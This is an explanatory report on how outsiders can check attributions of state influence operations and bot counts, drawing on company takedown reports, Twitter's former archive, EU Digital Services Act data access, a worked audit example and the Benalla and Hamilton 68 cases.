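Microsoft's definitions of confidence levels follow those of the US intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means that analysts have high-quality information or that the question allows a solid judgement, though they could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

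In this usage, confidence describes the basis for a judgement, while words such as "likely" describe the chance that something is true. Someone who has thoroughly tested a coin can be highly confident that its chance of landing heads is 50%. US analytic standards therefore don't allow analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In January 2017, the CIA, FBI and NSA all judged that Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump's election chances, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

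Smith and colleagues blur this distinction in a table comparing several scales, where they put moderate confidence (40–59 out of 100) in the same row as "even chance". They also give Microsoft's model five levels, although it has three. On their own scale, 60–79 is "high" and 80 or more is "very high", yet they call their finding of at least 80% "high". A reader comparing two attributions would need to know which scale each used.

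"We assess with moderate confidence that China runs this network" does not mean that the chance is about 50% or that the claim is proven, and it leaves open whether the Chinese government ordered the work. Analysts may also have different levels of confidence about different accounts, such as high confidence about an official embassy account and low confidence about the anonymous accounts that repeat its posts.

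Outsiders can't tell from the phrase whether the analysts weighed the evidence well, and governments often withhold that evidence. Pamment and Smith report that 46% of the section on Russian influence operations was blacked out in the Mueller report, the US special counsel's account of interference in the 2016 election.

### Doppelgänger's documents and Alabama's false flag

Doppelgänger is a campaign that copies the websites of news organisations such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point*. EU DisinfoLab and the Swedish organisation Qurium described it in September 2022. That December, Meta attributed it to two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Struktura. The EU has since imposed sanctions on both, and the EEAS also names them as the operators.

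Outsiders got much better evidence in September 2024. The US Justice Department published an FBI affidavit, a sworn statement it had used to get a warrant to seize 32 web domains. The affidavit alleged that the two companies and the Russian organisation ANO Dialog worked under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. Its exhibits included internal planning documents with English translations. The same month, a group of European news organisations reported on leaked files from Social Design Agency.

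This evidence concerns both who ran the campaign and who directed it. Readers can compare the plans with the websites and articles that later appeared. The affidavit is one side's account, and the FBI had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. Leaked files can also be incomplete or false. But a forger would have had to invent plans that matched a large campaign already visible online, and deceive both the FBI and the journalists. The files are weaker evidence of Doppelgänger's influence, because a contractor has an incentive to tell its client that the work is going well.

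The 2017 US Senate race in Alabama shows how easily someone can plant simpler clues. That October, the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, suddenly gained many Twitter followers that appeared to be Russian, and news organisations reported it. In December 2018 the *New York Times* revealed an internal report from a small group of Americans who had worked against Moore. The report described a "false flag" operation intended to make people think a Russian botnet was supporting him.

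The names and language on the profiles pointed to Russia. Russia also seemed to have a motive, since many people already believed that it favoured Republicans. An outsider could have confirmed all these clues and still accused the wrong country. Twitter's login records might have helped, unless the operators had disguised their location too.

One participant was the head of New Knowledge, a cybersecurity firm that later helped the Senate Intelligence Committee analyse Russian influence operations. People with that expertise know which clues investigators look for, so they know which ones to fake. He called the project a small experiment and said he didn't recognise the claim about a botnet. The internal report might have exaggerated what the group did, as a contractor might exaggerate its own work. The report is good evidence that someone on the project wanted credit for making the followers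 look Russian, but without Twitter's records outsiders can't confirm who created the accounts.

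## What do company reports let outsiders verify?

On 27 August 2026, Meta and X both announced that they had found networks of fake accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) is more than 50 pages long and gives the size and following of each influence network, with pictures of some of the posts. X published a single post about the farm of 200,000 accounts it had found, and named none of the accounts. Outsiders can't see login records, so what they can check depends largely on what a company chooses to publish.

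### What the current reports contain

Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025 and now publishes about two a year, according to its own list (Meta, 2026). Google renamed its series from *TAG Bulletin* (2026) to *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) but still lists takedowns by quarter. OpenAI marked two years of threat reports in February with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) and published others in June and August.

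TikTok began publishing separate reports on influence operations in May 2024, according to The Boston Globe (2024). TechBriefly's *No more secrets TikTok's full disclosure on influence groups* (2024) describes their format. By September 2025, TikTok was calling them monthly disclosures (TikTok, 2025). Its *Report March 2026* (2026) shows that it was still reporting under the EU's disinformation code.

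X does not publish a regular series of reports. Twitter added nothing to its public archive of state-backed operations after December 2021, and its consortium for researchers stalled after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. DiResta calls the August 2026 post X's first public takedown in years.

| Source | Accounts and posts shown | Detection and attribution | Reach | Errors, and data released |
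|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August 2026 | Number of accounts, some Page names and web domains, sample images | "Links" to people in a country; sometimes how Meta found the network | Followers and advertising spend | No error figures for networks; technical indicators on GitHub |
| Google, July 2026 | Number of channels, language and political slant | Often a country, without evidence; occasional credit for a lead | None | None |
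| TikTok, 2024 format | Number of accounts | Brief description of each network's aims | Followers | Accuracy data for videos only; separate research tools |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Screenshots and hashtags, but not the number of banned accounts | Language of prompts, use of VPNs, documents that users uploaded | Rating on a scale of how far a campaign spread | None |
| X, August 2026 | Two totals and some screenshots | "Suspected Chinese" | None | None |
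| Twitter's archive, 2018–2021 | Every post, with coded names for small accounts | A country or state-linked actor, with a short explanation | Likes and reposts for each post | No error rates; full download |

In August 2024, Microsoft named fake American news sites that anyone could visit, such as Nio Thinker and Savannah Time, and tied them to Iran. In April 2025, Anthropic described a business that had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake personas for paying clients, but said it had not confirmed whether any state was involved.

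Google's entries are the least useful for checking. In one from May 2026, the company says it removed 157 US-linked YouTube channels that supported one American party and criticised another, but it doesn't name the parties or the channels. Of the 94 entries for April and May, 44 give no country of origin, and one describes a campaign that both supported and criticised the South Korean government.

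Meta provides far more detail, but mostly about what the accounts did. In nine case studies at the end of its section on influence operations, it attributes networks to people such as "individuals in Russia" or "a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" without explaining the links. It says how it found four of the nine, but for three of those it says only that it investigated. Meta doesn't name a government as the operator or client in any of the nine.

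Readers can easily miss the restraint in a company's attribution. Meta wrote that 35 accounts posing as Americans had links to "actors in Iran", but Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) described them as an "Iranian regime-linked network".

Meta's follower counts are also an imperfect measure of reach. An Israeli for-hire network had about 248,000 followers on Instagram, but it ran automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular. Meta doesn't say how many of the followers were real people.

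Meta, Google, OpenAI and X don't report how often they mistake genuine accounts for members of a network, or how many account owners appeal. Meta does publish an error rate for its ordinary moderation, where about one in ten content removals was a mistake, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). TikTok (2026) likewise points to data on how accurately it removes videos. Investigators who spend weeks on one network may well make fewer mistakes than an automated filter, but there are no published figures to show it.

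### Two reports on one operation

In August 2026, Meta and OpenAI both described an operation built around the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts in Israel. Comparing their reports shows how much a reader can check.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that users in Russia had used ChatGPT to generate posts promoting the institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The site had credited one, about migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Anyone can check this part of the accusation by comparing the articles with the originals, as long as the pages or archived copies remain online.

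The evidence for a Russian origin is much harder to check. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, but only OpenAI can see those conversations. The one clue readers can see is in an article about Germany, which mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", apparently a mistranslation of "traffic-light coalition", the nickname for a former German government. *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages, so the mistake doesn't identify a country.

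Meta also found links to people in Russia. It discovered the network after OpenAI had shared information with it, so the finding isn't fully independent. But Meta had different records, including payments of about $6,400 for advertising, some of them in Guatemalan quetzales. Its agreement makes the attribution more credible, though less so than if Meta had found the network by itself.

Someone who read only Meta's report would think the operation simpler and smaller than it was. Meta calls the institute a fabricated think tank, but OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel might have represented it at conferences. OpenAI couldn't determine their relationship to the operators. Meta counted only about 200 followers for the Facebook Pages and 200 for the Instagram accounts, while OpenAI found that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

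### Twitter's public archive

Twitter used to release much more. In October 2018 it published the posts of 3,841 accounts that it had tied to the Internet Research Agency and 770 that it thought might come from Iran. It kept releasing data on more operations for three years. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), a study of coordination, reports that Twitter released more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, including every tweet since each account's creation.

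Anyone could use Twitter's archive to check what the accounts had posted, when they were active and whether people had responded. It contained no login records, so researchers usually had to trust Twitter about who ran the accounts. Outsiders can still catch a mistake, as with the 228 accounts that Twitter first linked to Russia and later to Venezuela, but they are unlikely to if the company doesn't release the accounts or their posts.

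In December 2021 Twitter announced the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which would give data to approved researchers instead of the general public. This let Twitter share more sensitive material, but also let it choose who could check its work.

On 26 October 2022, the consortium's members received the data on the six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the US midterms. Musk bought the company the next day. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November and reported that most of the tweets had no likes.

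The analysts could use the data for more than counting likes. DiResta says they discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution and found activity by a few of the Iranian accounts on Reddit. The networks had mostly failed to find an audience, but the analysts found that the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

### How takedowns became ground truth

Researchers who build detectors need examples of accounts from influence operations, and Twitter's archive became a major source. Seckin and colleagues took 26 labelled operations from it, which Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors, and added about 303,000 control accounts. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* still used the collection in October 2026. All the operations predate ChatGPT, so a detector's good score on them is weak evidence that it can find networks that use language models to write their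 posts.

The collection is also less varied than a count of 26 operations implies. Seckin and colleagues note that Twitter's documentation would justify merging two of the Venezuelan operations, two of the Chinese, two of the Russian and three of the Iranian, which would leave 21. A detector trained on one part of a split operation and tested on another would appear better at recognising unfamiliar operations than it is.

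Some countries also contribute far more accounts than others. In a table by Pantè and colleagues, Iran, Russia, and Egypt and the UAE (counted together) make up 13,718 of the 17,387 operation accounts, or 79%, while Bangladesh has 11. If a study pools all the accounts, its score mostly reflects those three sources, but averaging across operations can give 11 accounts as much weight as several thousand.

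A more basic problem is that the labels come from a company's own enforcement. Suppose an operation has 1,000 accounts, and the platform catches 600 careless ones but misses 400 careful ones. A detector is then tested and flags 540 of the 600 and 40 of the 400. Its recall is 90% measured against the platform's labels, but its true recall is 58%. If any of those 40 accounts are among the controls, they count as false positives even though the detector was right.

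The labels can also hide false positives. If 60 of the 600 accounts belonged to genuine users, a detector that flagged those 60 would be scored as correct on them. A better detector that didn't flag them would have a lower measured recall.

This circularity is only partial. Twitter had login records that outside researchers lacked, so when a detector that uses only public posts picks out the same accounts, two kinds of evidence may agree. The strength of that agreement as evidence depends on how Twitter found each operation. If its staff started from accounts posting identical text, a detector that searches for identical text mostly repeats their work.

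Most of the labels have never been independently checked. Seckin and colleagues describe the operation posts as "verified by a social media platform", which means that the company making the accusation also confirmed it. Stanford's researchers analysed many takedowns, but they started with accounts the platforms had given them. Outsiders can't easily use Seckin's collection to check its labels, because the team replaced account names, post numbers and web addresses with codes to protect users' privacy.

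Even a published correction may not affect a detector's score. After Twitter attributed the 228 accounts to a different country, they would still have counted as operation accounts in a test that compared such accounts with controls. The correction would matter much more in a study of whether different states work together.

The labels also apply to whole accounts. If operators took over a real person's old account, the data includes that person's earlier posts, and a detector trained on individual posts would learn to treat those earlier posts as part of the operation.

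The controls do not closely match every operation. The median operation shares 31% of its hashtags and 44% of its active dates with its controls, and one Iranian operation shares only 3% of its hashtags. A detector could separate that operation's accounts from the controls partly because the two groups discussed different subjects.

### X's 200,000 accounts

X's announcement in August 2026 gave outsiders very little to test. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China, the size of their audience or what the other 199,000 or more accounts were doing. TechRadar's headline nevertheless says the farm had been posting "to thousands of followers".

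The screenshots in X's post did provide a lead. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, noticed the obscure hashtag capacityauction in them and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. Stan reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January. Several linked to local news about an auction held by PJM, an American grid operator, and others carried AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

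At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, and Linvill thinks X probably suspended them before they could gain followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said.

This is good evidence that the campaign had little reach. X had chosen the screenshots, presumably as striking examples, and many of the accounts using the same hashtag got no response. But it doesn't quite prove that nobody saw the posts, and the 59 accounts are only about 30% of the 200. They aren't a random sample, since a search for one obscure hashtag misses accounts that used more popular hashtags, and some of those accounts might have reached more people.

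Linvill's search could not show who owned the accounts, but OpenAI had more evidence about that. Two months before X's announcement, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described ChatGPT users who had asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction. Accounts that were likely fake then posted the comics on X with the hashtag #capacityauction.

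OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and uploaded work reports about building accounts that could escape detection. OpenAI's attribution is more specific than X's "suspected Chinese", but outsiders can't read the prompts, and OpenAI describes the work reports instead of reproducing them.

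OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, because it needs data centres and the second campaign in its report attacked OpenAI itself. But it wrote that neither campaign seemed to have gained much genuine engagement, which made the story less dramatic.

The two companies were probably describing the same campaign. Their reports share the hashtag, the cartoons and the phrase "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI". Anyone who cites the reports as separate discoveries may therefore be counting one campaign twice.

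Outsiders still can't test the figure of 200,000. The 200 were only 0.1% of the total, and X didn't say whether the rest ever posted about politics.

X may have found a supplier that sells accounts to many customers. Meta reported about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, which it thinks someone was storing for later use. If X's farm was similar, the 200 accounts could have belonged to one Chinese client, and the rest might have had nothing to do with China's government. This is speculation, but outsiders can't rule it out from X's announcement.

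### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies usually say they don't publish more because they want to protect people's privacy and avoid teaching operators how to escape detection.

The privacy concern is legitimate. Fake accounts may use stolen photographs, some may be real people's hacked accounts, and a genuine user removed by mistake could end up on a public list of foreign agents. In its public files, Twitter used codes in place of names for accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, and it gave approved researchers the originals. This protection is incomplete, because someone with an old copy of a tweet can search for its text and find out who posted it. Still, a company can release posts and dates this way without publishing a list of names.

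There is also evidence that operators adapt. The operators' work reports, which OpenAI found, included a detailed study of how Facebook's systems worked. The study recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. Publishing exactly which device or login pattern exposed a network would help such operators avoid detection.

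A list of suspended accounts would help the operators much less than details of detection methods would, because they can already see which of their accounts no longer work, and the posts were public. The risk that operators will adapt is therefore a good reason to withhold some detection methods, but not to withhold everything.

Another drawback of publishing posts is that other groups can imitate them. Facebook was reluctant to name a culprit in July 2018 because of this possibility.

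Twitter's record suggests that companies can reveal more than X did. In August 2019, Twitter exposed a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, compares this campaign with X's disclosure because the campaign involved 936 accounts and a wider network of about 200,000. Twitter released the data for the 936 accounts and explained that some had connected from specific Chinese internet addresses that the country's ban on Twitter did not block.

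Even then, Twitter did not release data on the wider network, so outsiders could examine less than 1% of the accounts. Seven years later, X disclosed about as many accounts and released data on none of them.

Privacy and adaptation were already concerns in 2018, so they don't explain why disclosure declined so much. DiResta blames politics, because critics portrayed this research as censorship. She helped run one of the projects they attacked, so she is not a neutral observer. Twitter's change of ownership is another likely cause.

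X could still release the posts and dates for all 200 accounts, with codes in place of names, as Twitter did for small accounts. Outsiders could then repeat Linvill's check on the whole group and look for coordination. X could do this without revealing how it found the accounts, but the files wouldn't prove who ran them.

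## What data can an outside checker get, and how is a check done?

When a company names no accounts, or a research team keeps its list private, a checker has to find the posts another way. This has become harder since X ended free research access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

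In October 2026, a story spread that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had knocked out large numbers of Russian propaganda bots. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) traces the story to a genuine chart showing a steep fall in automated internet traffic. But much of the apparent confirmation came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant. To test the claim, a checker would need a list of suspected bots compiled before the strikes, and everything those accounts posted before and after the strikes.

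### What outsiders can collect in late 2026

X sells access to posts through an API, an interface that lets a program request data, and the cost rises with the amount requested. Its terms forbid scraping, which means collecting data from the website automatically. Checking a few hundred accounts may be affordable, but collecting everything that thousands of accounts posted during an election can cost far more.

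Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers at universities and non-profits can apply to use it, but commercial newsrooms can't. Users generally have to analyse the data in a secure environment. The library has also left out personal profiles with small followings, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for fake accounts, since most of them have few followers.

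TikTok has a research API for approved academic and non-profit researchers in certain countries, with a daily limit on requests. On Bluesky, anyone can record the stream of public posts or download an account's public history without applying. This makes Bluesky a good place to test a method, although the results may not carry over to X, which has different users and bots.

None of these sources includes logins, devices or IP addresses. They also don't help much after a takedown, because a suspended account's posts normally disappear from the API as well as the website. Research terms often require users to delete their own copies of removed posts too. Checkers then depend on posts that someone saved earlier. Linvill, for example, searched Clemson's archive for X's data-centre accounts. Such archives are incomplete because they usually contain only posts that matched someone's search terms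 at the time, and outsiders may need a personal contact to use them.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of this data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Researchers' access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, describes the two routes researchers can use to get it.

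Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act covers public data. Researchers at non-profit organisations as well as universities can use it, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They apply directly to the platform, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper, notes that the public data includes real-time data where technically possible.

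Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, which could include the login and device records behind an attribution. Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reported that these rules took effect on 29 October 2025. According to slides from the European Commission's research centre, published by EU DisinfoLab (2025), a researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which decides whether to grant "vetted" status and then sends the request to the platform. The platform can suggest how to provide the data, but the coordinator decides, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex.

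The platform can ask the coordinator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform could easily make the second argument about the signals it uses to detect fake accounts. It would then have to propose another way to meet the request, such as letting researchers inspect the records without copying them.

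Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. These include risks to elections, so a study of a covert network could qualify. Someone who only wants to contest being called a bot could not use them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, listed further obstacles. Vetted researchers must belong to an academic institution, though it can be outside the EU, and they need a separate application for each platform. They also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these highly superficial so far.

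The first requests have moved slowly. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A note by the law firm Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the large platforms, had rejected one application. Bruns wrote that coordinators had not approved any by 16 September, more than ten months after the rules took effect.

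On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025) lists three breaches: X failed to give researchers access to public data, its advertising archive lacked transparency, and the design of its blue checkmarks was deceptive. The Commission found that anyone could pay for a checkmark, so a checker can't treat one as evidence that an account is genuine.

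Brandstätter and Crofts (2026) reported in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* that Elon Musk and several X companies challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. In a statement quoted by Brussels Signal (2026), X said the fine was the first for non-compliance under the DSA. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X must still comply unless the court orders otherwise.

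Vetted access may also become useful for checking AI companies. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then try to request the kind of records OpenAI bases its attributions on, though it's unclear how much of ChatGPT the search engine designation covers.

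### From a bare assertion to the login records

How much a checker can find out depends on what the accuser provides:

| What the accuser provides | What a checker can do | Errors this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion | Compare it with known facts | Contradictions, such as impossible dates |
| A description of the method | Run the method on accounts of known type | A detector that often flags people |
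| Sample posts | Search for the posts and the responses to them | Misdescribed posts and exaggerated reach |
| A list of the accused accounts | Inspect a random sample | Genuine users on the list |
| All the data, including unflagged accounts, and the code | Repeat the analysis with other thresholds and control accounts | Missed accounts, calculation mistakes and results that depend on one setting |
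| Confidential access to internal records | Examine logins, devices and payments | Accounts wrongly linked to each other or to an operator |

A description of the method can be useful if the tool is public, because an outside checker can then test the tool. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on accounts they knew belonged to real people, and it classed 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots. But such a test can't identify which accounts another study misclassified. When Gallwitz and Kreil asked the people who had run such studies for their lists of accounts, only Dunn and colleagues provided one. Keller and Klinger could not give them a single credible example of a social bot.

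Sample posts are weak evidence about the rest of a network, because the accuser usually picks the most striking ones. A random sample of the same size would be much more informative, and a checker can draw one from a full list of accused accounts. That list leaves out any bots that the detector missed, so the checker also needs the unflagged accounts to look for them.

Confidential inspection is the only level that can directly test whether accounts shared devices or logins, and it can be done with a small sample. Suppose an inspector draws 300 accounts at random from the 200,000 that X attributed to one farm, and the login records tie all 300 to the same operator. Then, at 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the 200,000, or 2,000 accounts, could belong to someone else. This works only if the inspector draws the sample and sees the original records instead of a summary. Readers would also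 have to trust the inspector, so it matters who chose the inspector and whether the inspector can publish an unfavourable result.

### Checking the claim that 40% are bots

Suppose a research firm says 40% of the 10,000 accounts discussing an election are bots. It has flagged 4,000 accounts and agrees to share the full list. A checker draws 200 of the flagged accounts and 200 of the others at random, mixes them together and removes the scores. Coders then judge all 400 without knowing which the detector flagged, because that knowledge could influence them.

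The coders first need a written definition, such as one that excludes people who only occasionally cross-post from Instagram. They can look at when the account posts, which program submits the posts and whether the account replies sensibly to other people. They should see posts from the period the firm studied, because the account may have changed since.

The coders confirm 130 of the 200 flagged accounts as bots, a precision of 65%. Because this is a sample, the precision for all 4,000 flagged accounts could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 72%. The coders also find 10 bots among the 200 unflagged accounts, or 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. To get the corrected share of bots, the checker weights each result by the size of its group:

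0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.29

The best estimate is therefore 29%, with a range of about 26% to 32% from sampling error. The firm's figure of 40% is too high. Applied to all 10,000 accounts, the results look like this:

| | Bots | People | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 2,600 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |
| Total | 2,900 | 7,100 | 10,000 |

The detector found about 90% of the bots, but it also flagged about 20% of the people. The firm's headline overstates the share of bots by 11 percentage points, and if the firm published its list, it would falsely accuse about 1,400 people.

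Some accounts will probably have disappeared by the time of the check. If 20 of the 70 flagged accounts that the coders couldn't confirm as bots no longer exist, precision could be anywhere from 65% (if none of the 20 were bots) to 75% (if all were). The checker should report both figures, because the platform may have suspended the accounts for being bots or their owners may have left.

Two hundred unflagged accounts are enough here, but the checker would need a much larger sample if the detector had flagged only 2% of the population. Even if coders found no bots among the 200, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged accounts could still be bots, which would mean almost three-quarters as many undetected bots as flagged accounts.

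### When the coders disagree

At least two people should judge every account independently. Suppose that the two coders in this example each call 130 of the flagged accounts and 10 of the unflagged ones bots, but don't always choose the same accounts:

| Group | Both say bot | Only one says bot | Neither says bot | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 115 | 30 | 55 | 85% | 0.67 |
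| Not flagged | 5 | 10 | 185 | 95% | 0.47 |

The coders agree more often about the unflagged accounts, but only because nearly all of those are obviously people. Of the 15 that at least one coder called a bot, they agreed on just five. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, accounts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each used every label as many times as before but assigned the labels at random. For the unflagged accounts it is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so 95% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

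Even if a third coder settles the 40 disagreements and arrives at the totals of 130 and 10, the checker should report how much the corrected share depends on the third coder's decisions. The share is 24.5% if an account counts as a bot only when both coders say so and 33.5% if one coder's opinion is enough, so the firm's 40% is too high either way.

Coders can also agree and both be wrong. Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that people label too many accounts as bots because news coverage leads them to expect many bots, they misjudge what current AI can do, and they have too narrow an idea of how normal people use Twitter. Two coders who both think no real person would repost 200 messages a day will both mislabel an enthusiast who does.

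Coders' mistakes can change the result substantially. If the coders mislabel 5% of genuine accounts as bots but catch every bot, the true share of bots in this example is about 25%, and all 10 unflagged accounts they labeled as bots could be genuine. If they mislabel no genuine accounts but miss a fifth of the bots, the true share is about 36%.

A checker can estimate these error rates by secretly including accounts whose type is already known, such as those of people the team has met and bots it has built. This helps only if the known accounts resemble the doubtful ones. Coders should also be allowed to answer "can't tell", since forcing a choice hides how little evidence some accounts provide.

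This check covers only automation, not coordination or who runs the accounts.

### The Benalla spreadsheets

This kind of audit requires the names of real accounts, and publishing those names can harm people. EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian non-profit, learned this in 2018.

That July, *Le Monde* identified Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Emmanuel Macron, as the man filmed striking a May Day demonstrator. The scandal produced a huge number of tweets, and EU DisinfoLab studied whether a small group of hyperactive accounts had inflated the discussion. It used data on 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities. It also compared accounts with earlier data on supposed closeness to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik.

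Critics demanded to see the method and the data. On 5 August a co-founder of EU DisinfoLab, who had done much of the analysis as a volunteer, posted spreadsheets through a public link. The organisation posted others two days later and published the study on 8 August. The files contained account names, and some included users' profile descriptions, which could reveal their religion or sexual orientation. One file labelled named people as "Russophile". More than 240 people complained to the French and Belgian data protection authorities.

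In its January 2022 ruling, *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), Belgium's Autorité de protection des données accepted that inviting public debate and answering critics were legitimate reasons to share data. It also accepted that EU DisinfoLab, acting as a journalist would, didn't have to notify everyone before doing the study. But it found that posting the files was unlawful because the organisation could have achieved the same purpose with coded names, case-by-case access and confidentiality agreements. The study had included a promise to give the raw data only to interested researchers and accredited journalists.

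EU DisinfoLab argued that Twitter names were already pseudonyms that users had chosen. The authority disagreed because some were real names and nobody had assessed how easily readers could identify the other users. It reprimanded both parties and fined the organisation €2,700 and the co-founder €1,200. Its first draft contained no fines, but the French authority objected.

The authority also wondered whether explaining the method, including how the commercial software collected tweets, might have made it unnecessary to publish raw data. I don't think an explanation would have been enough for an audit. EU DisinfoLab had acknowledged some false positives in one of the four communities, and a description of the software wouldn't have helped anyone find them.

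The ruling didn't assess whether the study was right. EU DisinfoLab had destroyed the disputed data in front of a bailiff in September 2018, but according to the ruling, copies were still circulating online more than three years later. A researcher who wanted to check the study properly could therefore no longer get the data from its authors, though anyone who had kept a copy could still look up the people in it.

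### Protecting the people on a list

Replacing names with codes is the simplest protection. A hash function always turns the same account name into the same string of characters, so anyone with a list of Twitter names can hash them all and look for matches, unless the publisher also uses a secret key. Even with a key, the text of a post can identify its author, as it could in Twitter's archive. Removing the text prevents this, but then coders can't judge the accounts. So coded data is better for checking calculations and coordination statistics than for finding people whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

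Codes may not be legally enough either. According to the ruling, a Belgian law that took effect after the Benalla files appeared lets researchers publish pseudonymised data, but not sensitive data such as political classifications.

A secure room, which may be a physical room or a remote computer system, lets checkers see the real accounts without taking the data away. This makes the full 400-account check possible, and the room's operator can review results before release to make sure they don't identify anyone. However, readers can't repeat the work. If the accuser runs the room, it may control which records are there, so an inspector should be able to compare a sample with the original system.

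Vetting reduces the risk that someone will misuse a list, but whoever does the vetting can exclude critics, as Twitter could with its research consortium. Under Article 40(4), a public regulator does the vetting, which is better for independence, but the process can be slow, with no approvals by September 2026. Vetting also tends to exclude journalists and the accused.

Notifying people before publishing their names gives them a chance to object. They may have evidence that no coder could find, such as proof of identity or an explanation for an odd posting pattern. If an accuser notifies 1,000 accounts and 50 owners prove they are genuine, at least 5% of the list is wrong. Many people will ignore the message or refuse to send identity documents to a stranger, so the true figure could be much higher, and not replying isn't evidence that an account is fake. Operators of fake accounts can also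 object, and advance notice gives them time to delete posts. An accuser can avoid that loss by saving the posts before sending notices.

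## What happened when prominent public accusations were tested?

From August 2017 to December 2018, a website called Hamilton 68 displayed the topics discussed by about 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the Washington think tank the German Marshall Fund, hosted the site. It said the site tracked Russian influence operations, but kept the account names secret. Journalists often cited the site as a tracker of Russian bots. In 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails showing that the company had identified the accounts, and that Yoel Roth, who later ran its trust and safety team, thought many of them belonged to genuine users.

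### How Hamilton 68 chose its accounts

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes three networks, each with thousands of accounts. One grew out of users who openly supported Russia, and another out of users who had spread disinformation at the same time as the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Accounts in the third seemed to use automation to boost the others. Analysts scored accounts on how much they interacted with the rest of their network and how similar they were to the starting accounts, then kept the most relevant.

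This procedure doesn't identify who runs an account. According to the document itself, the list mixed accounts the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" supporters with little or no connection to it, and people those two groups had influenced. Interaction scores can't distinguish people persuaded by Russian propaganda from people who already agreed with it. J.M. Berger, who developed much of the method, wrote at the launch that some people come to such views in other ways.

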